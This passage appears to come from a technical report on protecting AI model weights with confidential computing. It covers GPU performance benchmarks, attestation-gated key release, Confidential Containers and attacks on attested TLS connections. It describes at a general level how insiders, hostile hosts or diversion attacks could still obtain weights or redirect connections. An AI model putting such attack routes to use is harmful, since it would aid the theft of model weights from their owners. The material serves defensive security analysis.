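The researchers tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs, which do not have the confidential mode. CloakLM reduced the share of memory in continuous stretches from 91% to 2% with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In one test, the researchers copied the GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 GB without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB with it.

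The CloakLM paper also reports a simulated attack on the PCIe bus, because the researchers did not have the hardware to tap it. The target was a small classifier with two possible answers. Without CloakLM, the stolen copy worked as well as the original, with an accuracy of about 90%. Shuffling the layers reduced the copy's accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing.

CloakLM did not measurably slow the models once they were running. The dummy traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to loading, depending on the model. It also increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. At that rate, a thief could still copy a 400 GB model in a little over an hour.

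Results under the eight-hour limit may not hold for a thief who keeps the scattered copy and works on it for months. Each page still contains readable weights, and patterns in the numbers might show which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues tested adapted versions of existing attacks, not new ones designed to defeat CloakLM, and they say they aim to make theft harder rather than keep the weights secret.

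## What confidential inference costs: measurements on H100 and B200 GPUs

According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, confidential mode performs comparably to running a model unencrypted. Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to conflict on how close the performance is. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that an H100 produced 15.0 to 17.5% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss on B200s of about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with standard software. Wang, Waqas and Smith work for Mozilla's Anonym, while Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential inference and so benefits from a low figure.

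### One H100 at Anonym

Wang and colleagues rented a Google Cloud server with one H100 and ran two models with and without confidential mode. They sent ten requests a second to Mistral-7B and five a second to Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Average result | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, confidential | Qwen3-30B, ordinary | Qwen3-30B, confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 279.6 s | 340.6 s | 394.6 s | 504.4 s |
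| Tokens per second, all requests | 1,458.7 | 1,239.3 | 993.8 | 820.3 |

The time to first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to ordinary throughput. The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential figure. Those percentages show how much extra capacity a company would need to make up for the loss.

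The waits of almost five minutes for the first word of an answer, which no user would accept, occurred because the server was badly overloaded. In a separate test it never completed more than 1.54 Mistral requests a second, or 1.32 in confidential mode. At ten arrivals a second, the nth request arrives after n/10 seconds but starts only after about n/1.54 seconds, or n/1.32 in confidential mode. Queueing alone would therefore make the average wait about 20% longer in confidential mode. The same calculation gives 25% for Qwen, so queueing probably explains most of the increase in time to first token.

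Once an answer had started, both models took about 15% longer to finish. Mistral took 40.4 seconds instead of 35.2, and Qwen took 22.8 instead of 19.9.

In the separate test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress. In confidential mode, Qwen's throughput reached its limit of 0.84 requests a second with 32 requests in progress. In ordinary mode, it kept rising until 40 were in progress, reaching 1.01 requests a second. At 32, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, because only the confidential server was already full. A company that tested only at low load could miss this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They did not trace the cause of the slowdown, and they do not name the serving software.

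### Eight B200s at Confidential.ai

Asad and Grunseid ran tests with and without confidential mode on the same server, disks and GPUs. Their main test ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. With 32 requests at a time, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, confidential mode reduced throughput on eight GPUs by 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. On four GPUs, it reduced throughput by 1.5%. These figures are medians of five runs per mode. Most of the other results for this model come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points.

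The high figures come from the standard version of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In confidential mode, it lost 34 to 39% of its throughput when running the small model Qwen3-8B on one GPU. A version adapted for confidential mode lost almost no throughput in most tests with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B.

The low figures also depend on long answers. When Asad and Grunseid shortened the answers from 2,048 tokens to 256, MiniMax's loss on eight GPUs rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. A company has less control over answer length than over its serving software, because users largely decide how long the answers are.

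### The cost of each command

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. They work for Phala, another confidential-computing company. The GPU's memory is unencrypted, so encryption doesn't slow calculations there. The delays arise when the CPU and GPU communicate.

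A GPU does nothing until the CPU sends it a command. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 more. A language model needs many commands for every token it writes. They built a test program that uses about 181 commands to imitate one decoding step, in which a model produces the next token for each of eight requests.

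The CPU can send these one at a time, or record them once as a CUDA graph and start the whole sequence with a single command.

| How the CPU sends the step | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One recorded graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

Confidential mode made the step 2.41 times as long with separate commands, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph.

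The 12-microsecond figure, multiplied by 181, accounts for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added. Asad and Grunseid do not break down the remaining 1.5 milliseconds. They describe 12 microseconds as a minimum and report about 31 microseconds per command when all eight GPUs belong to one confidential system. Reading the finished token back is unlikely to account for the rest, since it took only 5.3 microseconds in a smaller test.

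The simplest explanation is that each command added more than 12 microseconds in this test; the average would have to be 20.5. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured an increase of 18.6 microseconds per command on a B300, which would add about 3.4 milliseconds to the whole step. Their employer, Tinfoil, also sells confidential inference.

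Real serving programs often cannot record the whole step. In Asad and Grunseid's test, vLLM, another widely used program, split the graph at every attention layer and still sent about 185 commands per step. A step with Qwen3.5-9B took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, which reduced throughput by a third. This loss shrinks when the server handles more requests at once, because the same commands then produce more tokens. Asad and Grunseid estimate it would fall to about 15% on a busy server.

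### Waiting for the finished token

After each step, the CPU copies the new tokens back from the GPU. Serving programs normally prepare the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the call that starts the copy does not return until the copy is complete, so the program has to wait before preparing the next step, and the GPU runs out of work. In the Qwen3-8B test, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%.

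The adapted version of SGLang moves the waiting to a separate thread so the main program can continue. Asad and Grunseid report that this cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in ordinary mode.

Yin and Wang found a simpler but less complete fix for vLLM. They switched off the feature that prepares the next step early, because it no longer saved time and still had costs of its own. On a B300, this changed the throughput of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as follows:

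| Early preparation | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| On (the default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

With the feature off in both modes, confidential mode reduces throughput by about 1%. But a company that now runs vLLM normally would drop from 4,522 to 4,104 tokens a second if it switched to confidential mode, a loss of 9%. Both figures are correct, so a buyer has to ask which baseline a vendor used. In a similar case, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 2% with a model that cannot use early preparation in either mode.

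Speculative decoding, another way of speeding up a model, can also increase the overhead of confidential inference. The system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, which requires more exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

### Loading 400 GB of weights

Asad and Grunseid found that only one CPU core at a time encrypted data for each GPU, which limited large transfers to about 10 GB per second. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads the rate fell to 5.4 GB per second.

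At 10 GB per second, 400 GB of weights takes 40 seconds to load. Elsewhere in the paper, Asad and Grunseid give a confidential rate of 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode. At those rates, loading would take 114 seconds instead of 8. They do not explain why their two confidential rates differ, but one possible reason is the kind of memory the program uses. Programs often "pin" memory in place so that the GPU can read it directly. But in confidential mode, Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB per second with pinned memory and 15 with unpinned memory.

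These times assume a single stream. A 400 GB model needs at least three B200s, each with its own encrypted connection, so loading them in parallel should be faster if the disks can keep up. Even a single GPU may not be limited to one core. Asad and Grunseid tested threads that shared one CUDA context (a program's working session with the GPU), but Yin and Wang used several processes with separate contexts and raised the rate on a B300 from 11.3 to 34.2 GB per second. At that speed, 400 GB would take about 12 seconds.

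Actual loading can be much slower. In Yin and Wang's test, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model. Their own loader, which sets up eight contexts in advance, took 8.4 seconds. They do not report how long the default loader takes in ordinary mode, so it is unclear how much of the 287 seconds was due to encryption.

A server that keeps one model in GPU memory incurs this overhead once, while a server that switches between models incurs it at every switch. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that took turns on one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher in ordinary mode, so confidential mode reduced it by about 31 to 41%. Once loaded, the models answered at the same speed in both modes, so the loss came from loading them. With a limit of 40 seconds per request,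 the server met the deadline for about 50% of requests in confidential mode and 70% in ordinary mode.

The overhead is even higher if a model does not fit on the GPU and the server has to keep moving weights back and forth. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park, Thans and colleagues, 2026) reports a throughput overhead of more than 150% in this case. Throughput cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably divided the drop by the confidential throughput, as Wang and colleagues did, which would make the actual drop more than 60%. *PipeLLM* (2024) reduces such losses on an H100 by predicting which data the GPU will need and encrypting it in advance.

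### Traffic between GPUs, and training

GPUs that share a model have to exchange results for every token, and B200s do so over encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 18% less bandwidth between GPUs, and the delay for a small message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They attribute the overhead that remains in their well-configured system to this encryption.

Verma and Drean's results suggest that most of the delay instead comes from setting up each exchange between GPUs. They found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, even though Hopper does not encrypt the links between GPUs. In confidential mode, Blackwell also loses a feature that lets the switches between GPUs add up results in transit, because the switches cannot read the encrypted data.

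Using fewer GPUs for each copy of a model reduces this overhead. In Asad and Grunseid's main test, four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as eight, so the other four could have run a second copy. The benefit was clearer in Verma and Drean's test of a large model, Kimi K2.6, on B300s. With one request at a time, confidential mode kept 59% of normal throughput on four GPUs but only 46% on eight.

Training requires heavy traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode made training on eight B200s 10 to 13% slower. For one model with 41 billion parameters, a step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. The range excludes their result with 8-bit numbers, which make the calculations faster. With those, a step took 24% longer in confidential mode.

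Verma and Drean found larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models. Throughput fell by 18 to 21% when they updated all the weights, and by 30 to 32% with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less computation per step but much of the same communication, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step. Verma and Drean ran each test once per mode and used different training software from Asad and Grunseid, which may explain part of the difference.

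### Running a model without a GPU

A small model can also run on the CPU alone. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Intel servers. On one processor, TDX reduced performance by 5.5 to 10.7% compared with running directly on the hardware. Part of that is normal virtual machine overhead, and the loss compared with an ordinary VM was 3 to 7%. With two processors, the overhead rose to between 12 and 24%, because data moving between them has to be encrypted and TDX did not reliably keep data in the memory closest to the processor using it.

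GPUs were much faster, but not always cheaper for small jobs. At 2025 cloud prices, a token from a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as one from a CPU. The CPU lost this price advantage at about 128 simultaneous short requests, or with much longer prompts. Chrapek and colleagues also considered CPUs more secure, but they published shortly before TEE.fail showed how to steal attestation keys from Intel servers.

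### Why the results differ

The table gives the loss of throughput compared with ordinary mode.

| Study | GPUs | Serving software | Load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Not named | Far above capacity | 15.0–17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | vLLM | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Standard SGLang | 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
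| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Adapted SGLang | 32 requests, long answers | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | vLLM | Various models and loads | 1–28% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | vLLM | 1–32 requests | 30–48% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Adapted SGLang | 4–256 requests | 1–7.5% |

Software explains the largest differences, and the version of a program can matter more than which program is used. Park and colleagues found losses of 1 to 13% with vLLM and 3 to 66% with SGLang, but Confidential.ai and NVIDIA got their best results with adapted versions of SGLang. Anonym's result falls between Confidential.ai's lowest and highest results and is close to the 14% that Verma and Drean suggest as a planning figure for busy Hopper GPUs.

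Confidential computing tends to take a larger share of speed from newer GPUs, because they calculate faster but their delays in communicating with the CPU do not shrink to match. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same model and software lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The often-quoted loss of less than 7% comes from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) and applies to the older Hopper generation.

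Many of the delays are fixed, so larger batches and longer prompts usually reduce the percentage loss by spreading them over more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found this pattern on the H200. Large models benefit for the same reason. On one H200, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1% for one with 70 billion.

In Anonym's tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than the smaller Mistral-7B because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than Mistral-7B uses. The GPU therefore does less work per token, and the delays take up a larger share of the total time. Yin and Wang saw the same pattern on the B300, where mixture-of-experts models lost 25 to 28% and models that use all their weights lost 13 to 14%.

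Across NVIDIA's 14 tests, the average performance loss was just under 4%. Only two tests reached 98% of normal performance, the figure in NVIDIA's headline claim of "up to 98%". The average loss is still small: a company can make up for it with about 4% more GPUs, whereas a 35% loss would require 54% more.

### What nobody measured

None of these studies reports how long attestation takes or how much longer a confidential system takes to start. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time step at start-up that does not delay individual requests. It does not say how long the step takes, which would matter to a company that starts many short-lived VMs or requests new quotes at regular intervals. Yin and Wang timed one part of start-up and found that assigning a group of connected B300s to a customer took 10 to 20 seconds.

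The studies also report averages and medians but not tail latency, the delay for the slowest few percent of requests. Users notice these delays, and confidential mode could lengthen them more than the median, especially on a server near capacity. Park and colleagues found that the overhead in total time per request was often twice the overhead in throughput.

Traffic between servers is another gap in the measurements. Very large models can span several servers, and some companies process prompts on one server and generate the answers on another. Asad and Grunseid say that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data must pass through the CPU, but they did not measure the effect. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work that put the limit at 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second in ordinary mode. At those rates, sending 400 GB from one server's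 GPUs to another's would take more than two minutes instead of ten seconds.

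## Releasing the key to encrypted weights only after attestation

An AI company that accepts the overhead of confidential inference can ship its weights encrypted and withhold the key until a server passes attestation. This is most useful when the server belongs to a customer, such as a bank that wants to run a proprietary model in its own building.

NVIDIA describes how to release the key only after attestation in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture last updated in June 2026. The introduction compares the two usual ways to offer a proprietary model. If the model stays in its owner's cloud, the weights are protected but the customer has to send its data out. If the owner hands over the weights, the data stays private but the customer can copy the model. NVIDIA presents its design as protecting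 both the weights and the data.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

The model owner prepares the software, and the customer, as the operator, runs it. The process has seven steps:

1. The model owner builds and signs a guest image, the disk image from which the confidential VM starts. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, it contains the serving program, an attestation client, GPU libraries and a few start-up and health-check functions. Nobody can log in to it.
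2. The owner encrypts the weights and places the key in a key management system, with a policy that lists the measurements allowed to receive it. The encrypted weights can travel inside the image or sit on the customer's storage, or the VM can download them later.
3. The operator sets up the firmware, switches on the GPU's confidential mode and starts the VM.
4. The verifier sends a new random number, and the VM returns evidence from the CPU and the GPU tied to that number.
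5. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware or software, revoked certificates and a GPU in the wrong mode.
6. The key broker checks who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key over a secure channel.
7. Software in the VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPU through the encrypted session. The server then starts to accept requests.

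NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version built with the security company Fortanix, which supplies the verifier and the key management system. NVIDIA validated it on Dell servers, each with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The list of supported processors still includes EPYC Milan. A model owner should leave Milan out of its policy because researchers have extracted the root seed from these chips.

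### Who must be trusted for what

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party a role. The table gives the five that matter most for the weights.

| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Define the approved software | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Decide which data enters the service and what the service may log | Readable weights and their keys |
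| Operator of the host | Start the VM correctly and keep it running | Readable weights, keys and the VM's decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Provide correct measurement and attestation tools, and patches | Production keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Enforce the release policy and keep audit records | Control of the host or the VM, by default |

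The key-release authority has the most power over the weights because it decides which measurements count as approved. NVIDIA lets each deployment choose who fills this role but says the model owner should control the policy for the model's key.

The customer also has to trust the model owner, because a malicious guest image could record prompts. NVIDIA lists this among the threats its design does not stop. The customer can limit where the VM may send data. For sensitive work, NVIDIA suggests reviewing the source code or getting an outside audit.

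The same list excludes bugs in the serving program, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, side channels and physical attacks. Excluding physical attacks is a serious limitation for this design, because the customer has the server in its own building and could attach a device like DDRop's.

### Failures and updates

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the failures an operator should expect:

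- The operator starts the VM with the wrong settings or the wrong image.
- The evidence from the CPU, GPU or firmware does not match the approved values.
- The GPU is not in confidential mode.
- The verifier's reference data is missing or out of date.
- The key service is offline or refuses the request.
- Someone tries to log in to the VM or attach a debugger.

For all but the last, the VM should get no key and the model should not start. NVIDIA recommends testing this before production with a harmless sample key. The tester changes one item, such as the start-up firmware or the number of virtual processors, and confirms that the key service withholds the key and reports the reason.

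A healthy server therefore cannot restart while the key service is down. A customer that moved a model into its own building to depend less on an outside API still needs the verifier and the key service at every start. If the building has no internet connection, someone also has to store NVIDIA's reference data there in advance.

Updates need coordination for the same reason. A new kernel, driver or serving program changes the measurement, and the key service will not release the key until the key-release authority has registered the new value. New firmware on the host can also change the evidence. An operator that installs an urgent security patch before the new value is registered could find that the model will not start. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator replace the VM in an emergency, but doing so does not give the operator any keys.

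### Confidential Containers: a Kata pod whose host is untrusted

NVIDIA has also published a version for Kubernetes, which reached general release in May 2026, according to the Kubernetes edition of its *Reference Implementations*. This version uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that puts a Kata pod inside a confidential VM. The project's *Design Overview* places the pod and its helper programs inside the protected region. The hypervisor, the other pods and the Kubernetes control plane, which manages the cluster, are outside it.

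Ordinary Kata trusts the host to unpack the container image, send commands to the Kata agent, and supply settings and passwords. A hostile host could use any of these to attack the pod without reading the VM's memory. For example, it could add a program to the image, or tell the agent to run a command that copies the weights to a shared disk.

With Confidential Containers, the guest itself downloads the image. It checks the signature, decrypts the image if necessary and unpacks it in protected memory, so the host never handles the readable contents. Starting a container this way takes longer than an ordinary start. NVIDIA tells administrators to raise a Kubernetes time limit from two minutes to more than five, because large images may not finish downloading in time.

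The host still has to start and stop containers, so the agent can't refuse every instruction and instead checks each one against a policy. According to slides from a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, the policy should reject all requests by default and allow only those the workload needs, such as starting an image with a particular hash. A tool generates the policy from the pod's configuration. As Edgeless Systems explains, the policy can restrict the details of a request as well as its type.

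Each workload needs its own policy, but the guest image is generic. The host therefore delivers the policy at start-up in a file called init-data. According to Kvant Cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), the file can also contain the key broker's address and the rules for checking container images. The host could substitute another file, but the hardware includes the file's hash in its signed evidence. The key broker has to compare that hash with an expected value. If it checks only the measurement of the guest image, it will miss the substitution, because the image has not changed.

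These policies can have gaps. The Kata flaw that let an untrusted host overwrite programs in the guest came from a file-copying rule that did not account for symbolic links, as Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In github.com/kata-containers/kata-containers* describes.

Secrets come from Trustee, a set of three services outside the pod. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the exchange. An agent in the guest sends CPU and GPU evidence to the key broker, which forwards it to the attestation service. The attestation service compares the evidence with reference values from the third service and can have NVIDIA check the GPU evidence. If the evidence is acceptable, the guest receives a token and uses it to request the key to the weights.

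NVIDIA warns that the host still controls settings passed to the pod in the usual Kubernetes way. If one of these settings controls whether a serving program logs prompts, a hostile host could turn logging on.

The Kata virtual machine also protects the customer's host from the model owner's software, which the customer may not be able to inspect. This is one of the few designs that protect each side from the other. But NVIDIA's release lists Kata 3.29, which predates the fixes in 3.31.0 for two flaws that exposed the host's files. NVIDIA's configuration may not use the affected features, but customers should check.

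Confidential.ai, the company behind one of the B200 benchmarks, protects a whole Kubernetes server instead of a single pod. The company's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the hardware measures what the server loads at launch, before the containers start, so every pod on the server produces the same attestation. The company had to create a separate identity for each workload before it could give a key to one pod and refuse it to another. Confidential Containers avoids this problem but needs a virtual machine for every pod.

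### Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) considers the same problem with three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider that runs the machines. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. When the model runs on a customer's premises, the customer is both the data owner and the service provider. The paper describes a reference design, not how Anthropic serves Claude.

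To get the weights, a program in the TEE creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. The key management system checks the report and uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights. Only the program has the matching private key needed to decrypt the reply, so a host that intercepts the reply cannot read it.

Users can protect their prompts in a similar way. The user's software checks the attestation report and encrypts the prompt with the report's public key, so the service provider forwards data it cannot read. If the encrypted connection ends at the service provider instead, the provider can read the prompt, and the system protects only the weights.

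The program in the TEE can read both the weights and the prompts, so the paper recommends that all three parties be able to inspect its source code. But whoever compiles the program could add something that is not in the source. The most direct remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same code and checks that the results are identical. In NVIDIA's architecture, reproducible builds are an extra for high-assurance deployments, and the model owner normally builds the image alone.

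Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient, and may already support attestation | The provider, or an intruder in the owner's cloud account, can change the policy |
| A machine that belongs to the model owner | The cloud provider cannot change the policy | Hard to build securely, and requests cross an outside network |
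| Inside the TEE, beside the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Hard to build, especially if the TEE has no permanent storage |

They interpret RAND's conditions for SL4 as effectively requiring the third option. By that reading, NVIDIA's separate key service does not qualify.

The paper also warns that the guarantee fails if anyone but the model owner controls the key service and only software rules protect it. This is a problem for NVIDIA's design, because its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the model owner load its keys into a key management system on the customer's premises. If the customer's administrators can edit that system's policy, they can take the key without attacking the confidential VM. The model owner could require a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys) that only it can administer. It could also run the key broker in its own confidential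 VM, as Confidential.ai does, though that protection again depends on the customer's processor.

Among the remaining risks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic highlight the "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. If the model owner replaces an approved image because it has a serious bug, but the key service still accepts the old measurement, the operator can start the old image, receive the key and exploit the bug. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells owners to preserve the earlier values when they update an image, so they can roll back if the update fails. This is reasonable, but the owner has to remove the old value from the policy once it knows that the old image is unsafe.

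The design does not cover the links between GPUs, or unencrypted copies of the weights left over from training and insecure backups. It also relies on the hardware makers' attestation keys staying secret, and TEE.fail extracted such keys from Intel servers four months after the paper came out.

The paper suggests a way to make the weights harder to steal without new hardware. For especially dangerous models, the owner can keep the key service offline and connect it only when an approved server needs to decrypt the weights. An intruder with access to the policy would then have far less time to use it.

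### The Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's architecture leaves the format of the release policy to the supplier of the key service. In September 2026 OPAQUE, another confidential-computing company, proposed an open format called the Weight Custody Manifest. A manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The company that built the model signs the manifest, as does the custodian, which runs the key service.

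The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains two precautions. The key broker stores the identity of the manifest it trusts, because otherwise a requester could write and sign its own permissive manifest and present it as genuine. As in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the broker also encrypts the model's key with a temporary public key from the attestation evidence, so that someone who only relays the evidence can't read the model's key.

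Siddique also describes a public demonstration in which a program requests a key twice, first with an approved measurement and then with a changed one. The broker grants the first request and refuses the second because the changed measurement is not on the approved list. This confirms that the comparison works, but the demonstration used no real chip. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

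OPAQUE says that it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. That would be better evidence, but outsiders cannot reproduce it with the public tests. The format is still a developer preview. Its most useful addition is the requirement that a server renew its permission at set intervals. A server that fails to renew must stop serving and wipe the key.

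### Three attackers

An administrator of the customer's host who attacks only through software can copy the encrypted weights and start any virtual machine (VM). A changed image gets no key, though, and the correct image keeps the key in memory that the host should not be able to read. This attacker does not get the weights as long as the processor, the GPU and the key service all work as intended. Mior and DDRop show how an operator can defeat the processor's protections. The administrator also controls everything that reaches the VM from outside, including its disk and network traffic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a bug in how the VM reads this data could let the host run code inside it.

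An insider who can get a new image approved can still get the weights. The insider adds a function that exports them, has the image's measurement registered and starts the image on genuine hardware. The attestation report is accurate, so the verifier accepts it and the key broker releases the key. This case falls under NVIDIA's exclusion of a compromised key-release administrator.

A signing key alone may not be enough to obtain the key to the weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires someone to register the hash of each guest image before the broker releases production keys, so the model owner can give signing and registration to different people. If a Confidential Containers policy specifies the exact hash of the container image, a new image needs a new policy and approval. If the policy accepts any image with the company's signature, the person who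 signs images can replace the serving program without anyone else's consent.

The Weight Custody Manifest requires both the builder and the custodian to sign a new measurement, which makes an insider attack harder. But the custodian may sign whatever the builder sends, so the second signature adds protection only if the custodian has the new code reviewed, or at least rebuilds it from source that somebody has reviewed.

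The third attacker exploits a bug in the approved serving program, for instance by sending a request that the program handles incorrectly. The measurement stays the same, so attestation does not help, and this attacker gets the weights too if there is a way to send them out. Similarly, Siddique points out that an approved program designed to allow weight export can still export the weights after it passes attestation.

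Limits on outgoing data are the usual defence against model theft. They can stop an outside attacker, and they also protect the customer's own data. But NVIDIA gives the customer control over the VM's network connections, so a customer who wants to steal the model can remove the limits. The servers on which NVIDIA validated the design have 200-gigabit-per-second network adapters, fast enough to copy a 400 GB model in 16 seconds. The model owner could put its own limit inside the guest image, but an attacker who took over the guest's kernel could remove it.

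The model owner therefore has to make the serving software hard to exploit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. That helps, but the large libraries that run models, such as PyTorch, have to stay.

### Revoking access after the key is released

A model owner revokes access by telling the key service to refuse further requests. NVIDIA's acceptance test for a disabled key passes if decryption fails when the VM starts. A running VM has already decrypted the weights, so it does not need the key again until it restarts, which could be months later.

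The Weight Custody Manifest's renewal rule shortens that time. With a one-hour interval, an honest server would stop within about an hour of revocation, even if the customer had cut its connection to the owner. Siddique notes that the rule needs a suitable clock and that the reference software cannot by itself guarantee that the key disappears from memory. Wiping the key would still leave the decrypted weights in CPU and GPU memory, so the server has to erase those too.

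| What the attacker has when the owner revokes access | Effect |
|---|---|
| An approved image that has not started | The broker refuses the key |
| A running VM with intact software | The VM stops at its next restart, or at its next failed renewal |
| A running VM that the attacker controls | The attacker can ignore the renewal rule until the VM restarts |
| The key and a copy of the encrypted weights | None |
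| A copy of the readable weights | None |

When a model is deployed on a customer's premises, stealing the key is as serious as stealing the weights, because the encrypted files are already there. The owner can re-encrypt the model with a new key, but the old key still decrypts any old copy the customer has kept.

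## What a valid attestation proves: the diversion attack on attested connections

Key brokers release keys and users send prompts over network connections. Even a genuine attestation report does not show that the machine it describes is the one at the other end of the connection. Attested TLS is meant to link the report to the connection. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, the server presents a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the server's name and public key. With attested TLS, the server presents signed evidence from its processor, either alongside the certificate or in place of it.

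Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors found two kinds of attack on attested connections. In a diversion attack, the client reaches the wrong machine, which presents acceptable evidence of its own. In a relay attack, the client checks evidence from the right machine but exchanges data with the attacker.

### An attested connection, step by step

Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI workloads, is a typical example. Its developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how its original design set up a connection:

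1. The client sends a random number in the first message of the handshake, the exchange that sets up a TLS connection.
2. A program in the confidential VM creates a new key pair for this connection.
3. The program hashes the public key together with the client's number and has the processor include the hash in an attestation report.
4. The program puts the report inside a certificate and sends it to the client.
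5. The client recomputes the hash, checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the measurements with its policy.

Researchers call this intra-handshake attestation because the evidence is sent inside the handshake. The client skips the usual certificate check because the certificate is self-signed or comes from a private authority.

### Diversion to another machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS protocol and a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body. Both replace the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns that a TEE is running the expected software, but not whose TEE it is. An attacker who controls the network can therefore redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

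If that server is intact, the client at least gets the software it expected, though the machine may be in a building where the attacker can open it. The attack is much worse if the attacker can sign the expected measurements with a stolen attestation key, which can come from any machine whose certificate nobody has revoked. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) lists TEE.fail and WireTap as practical examples.

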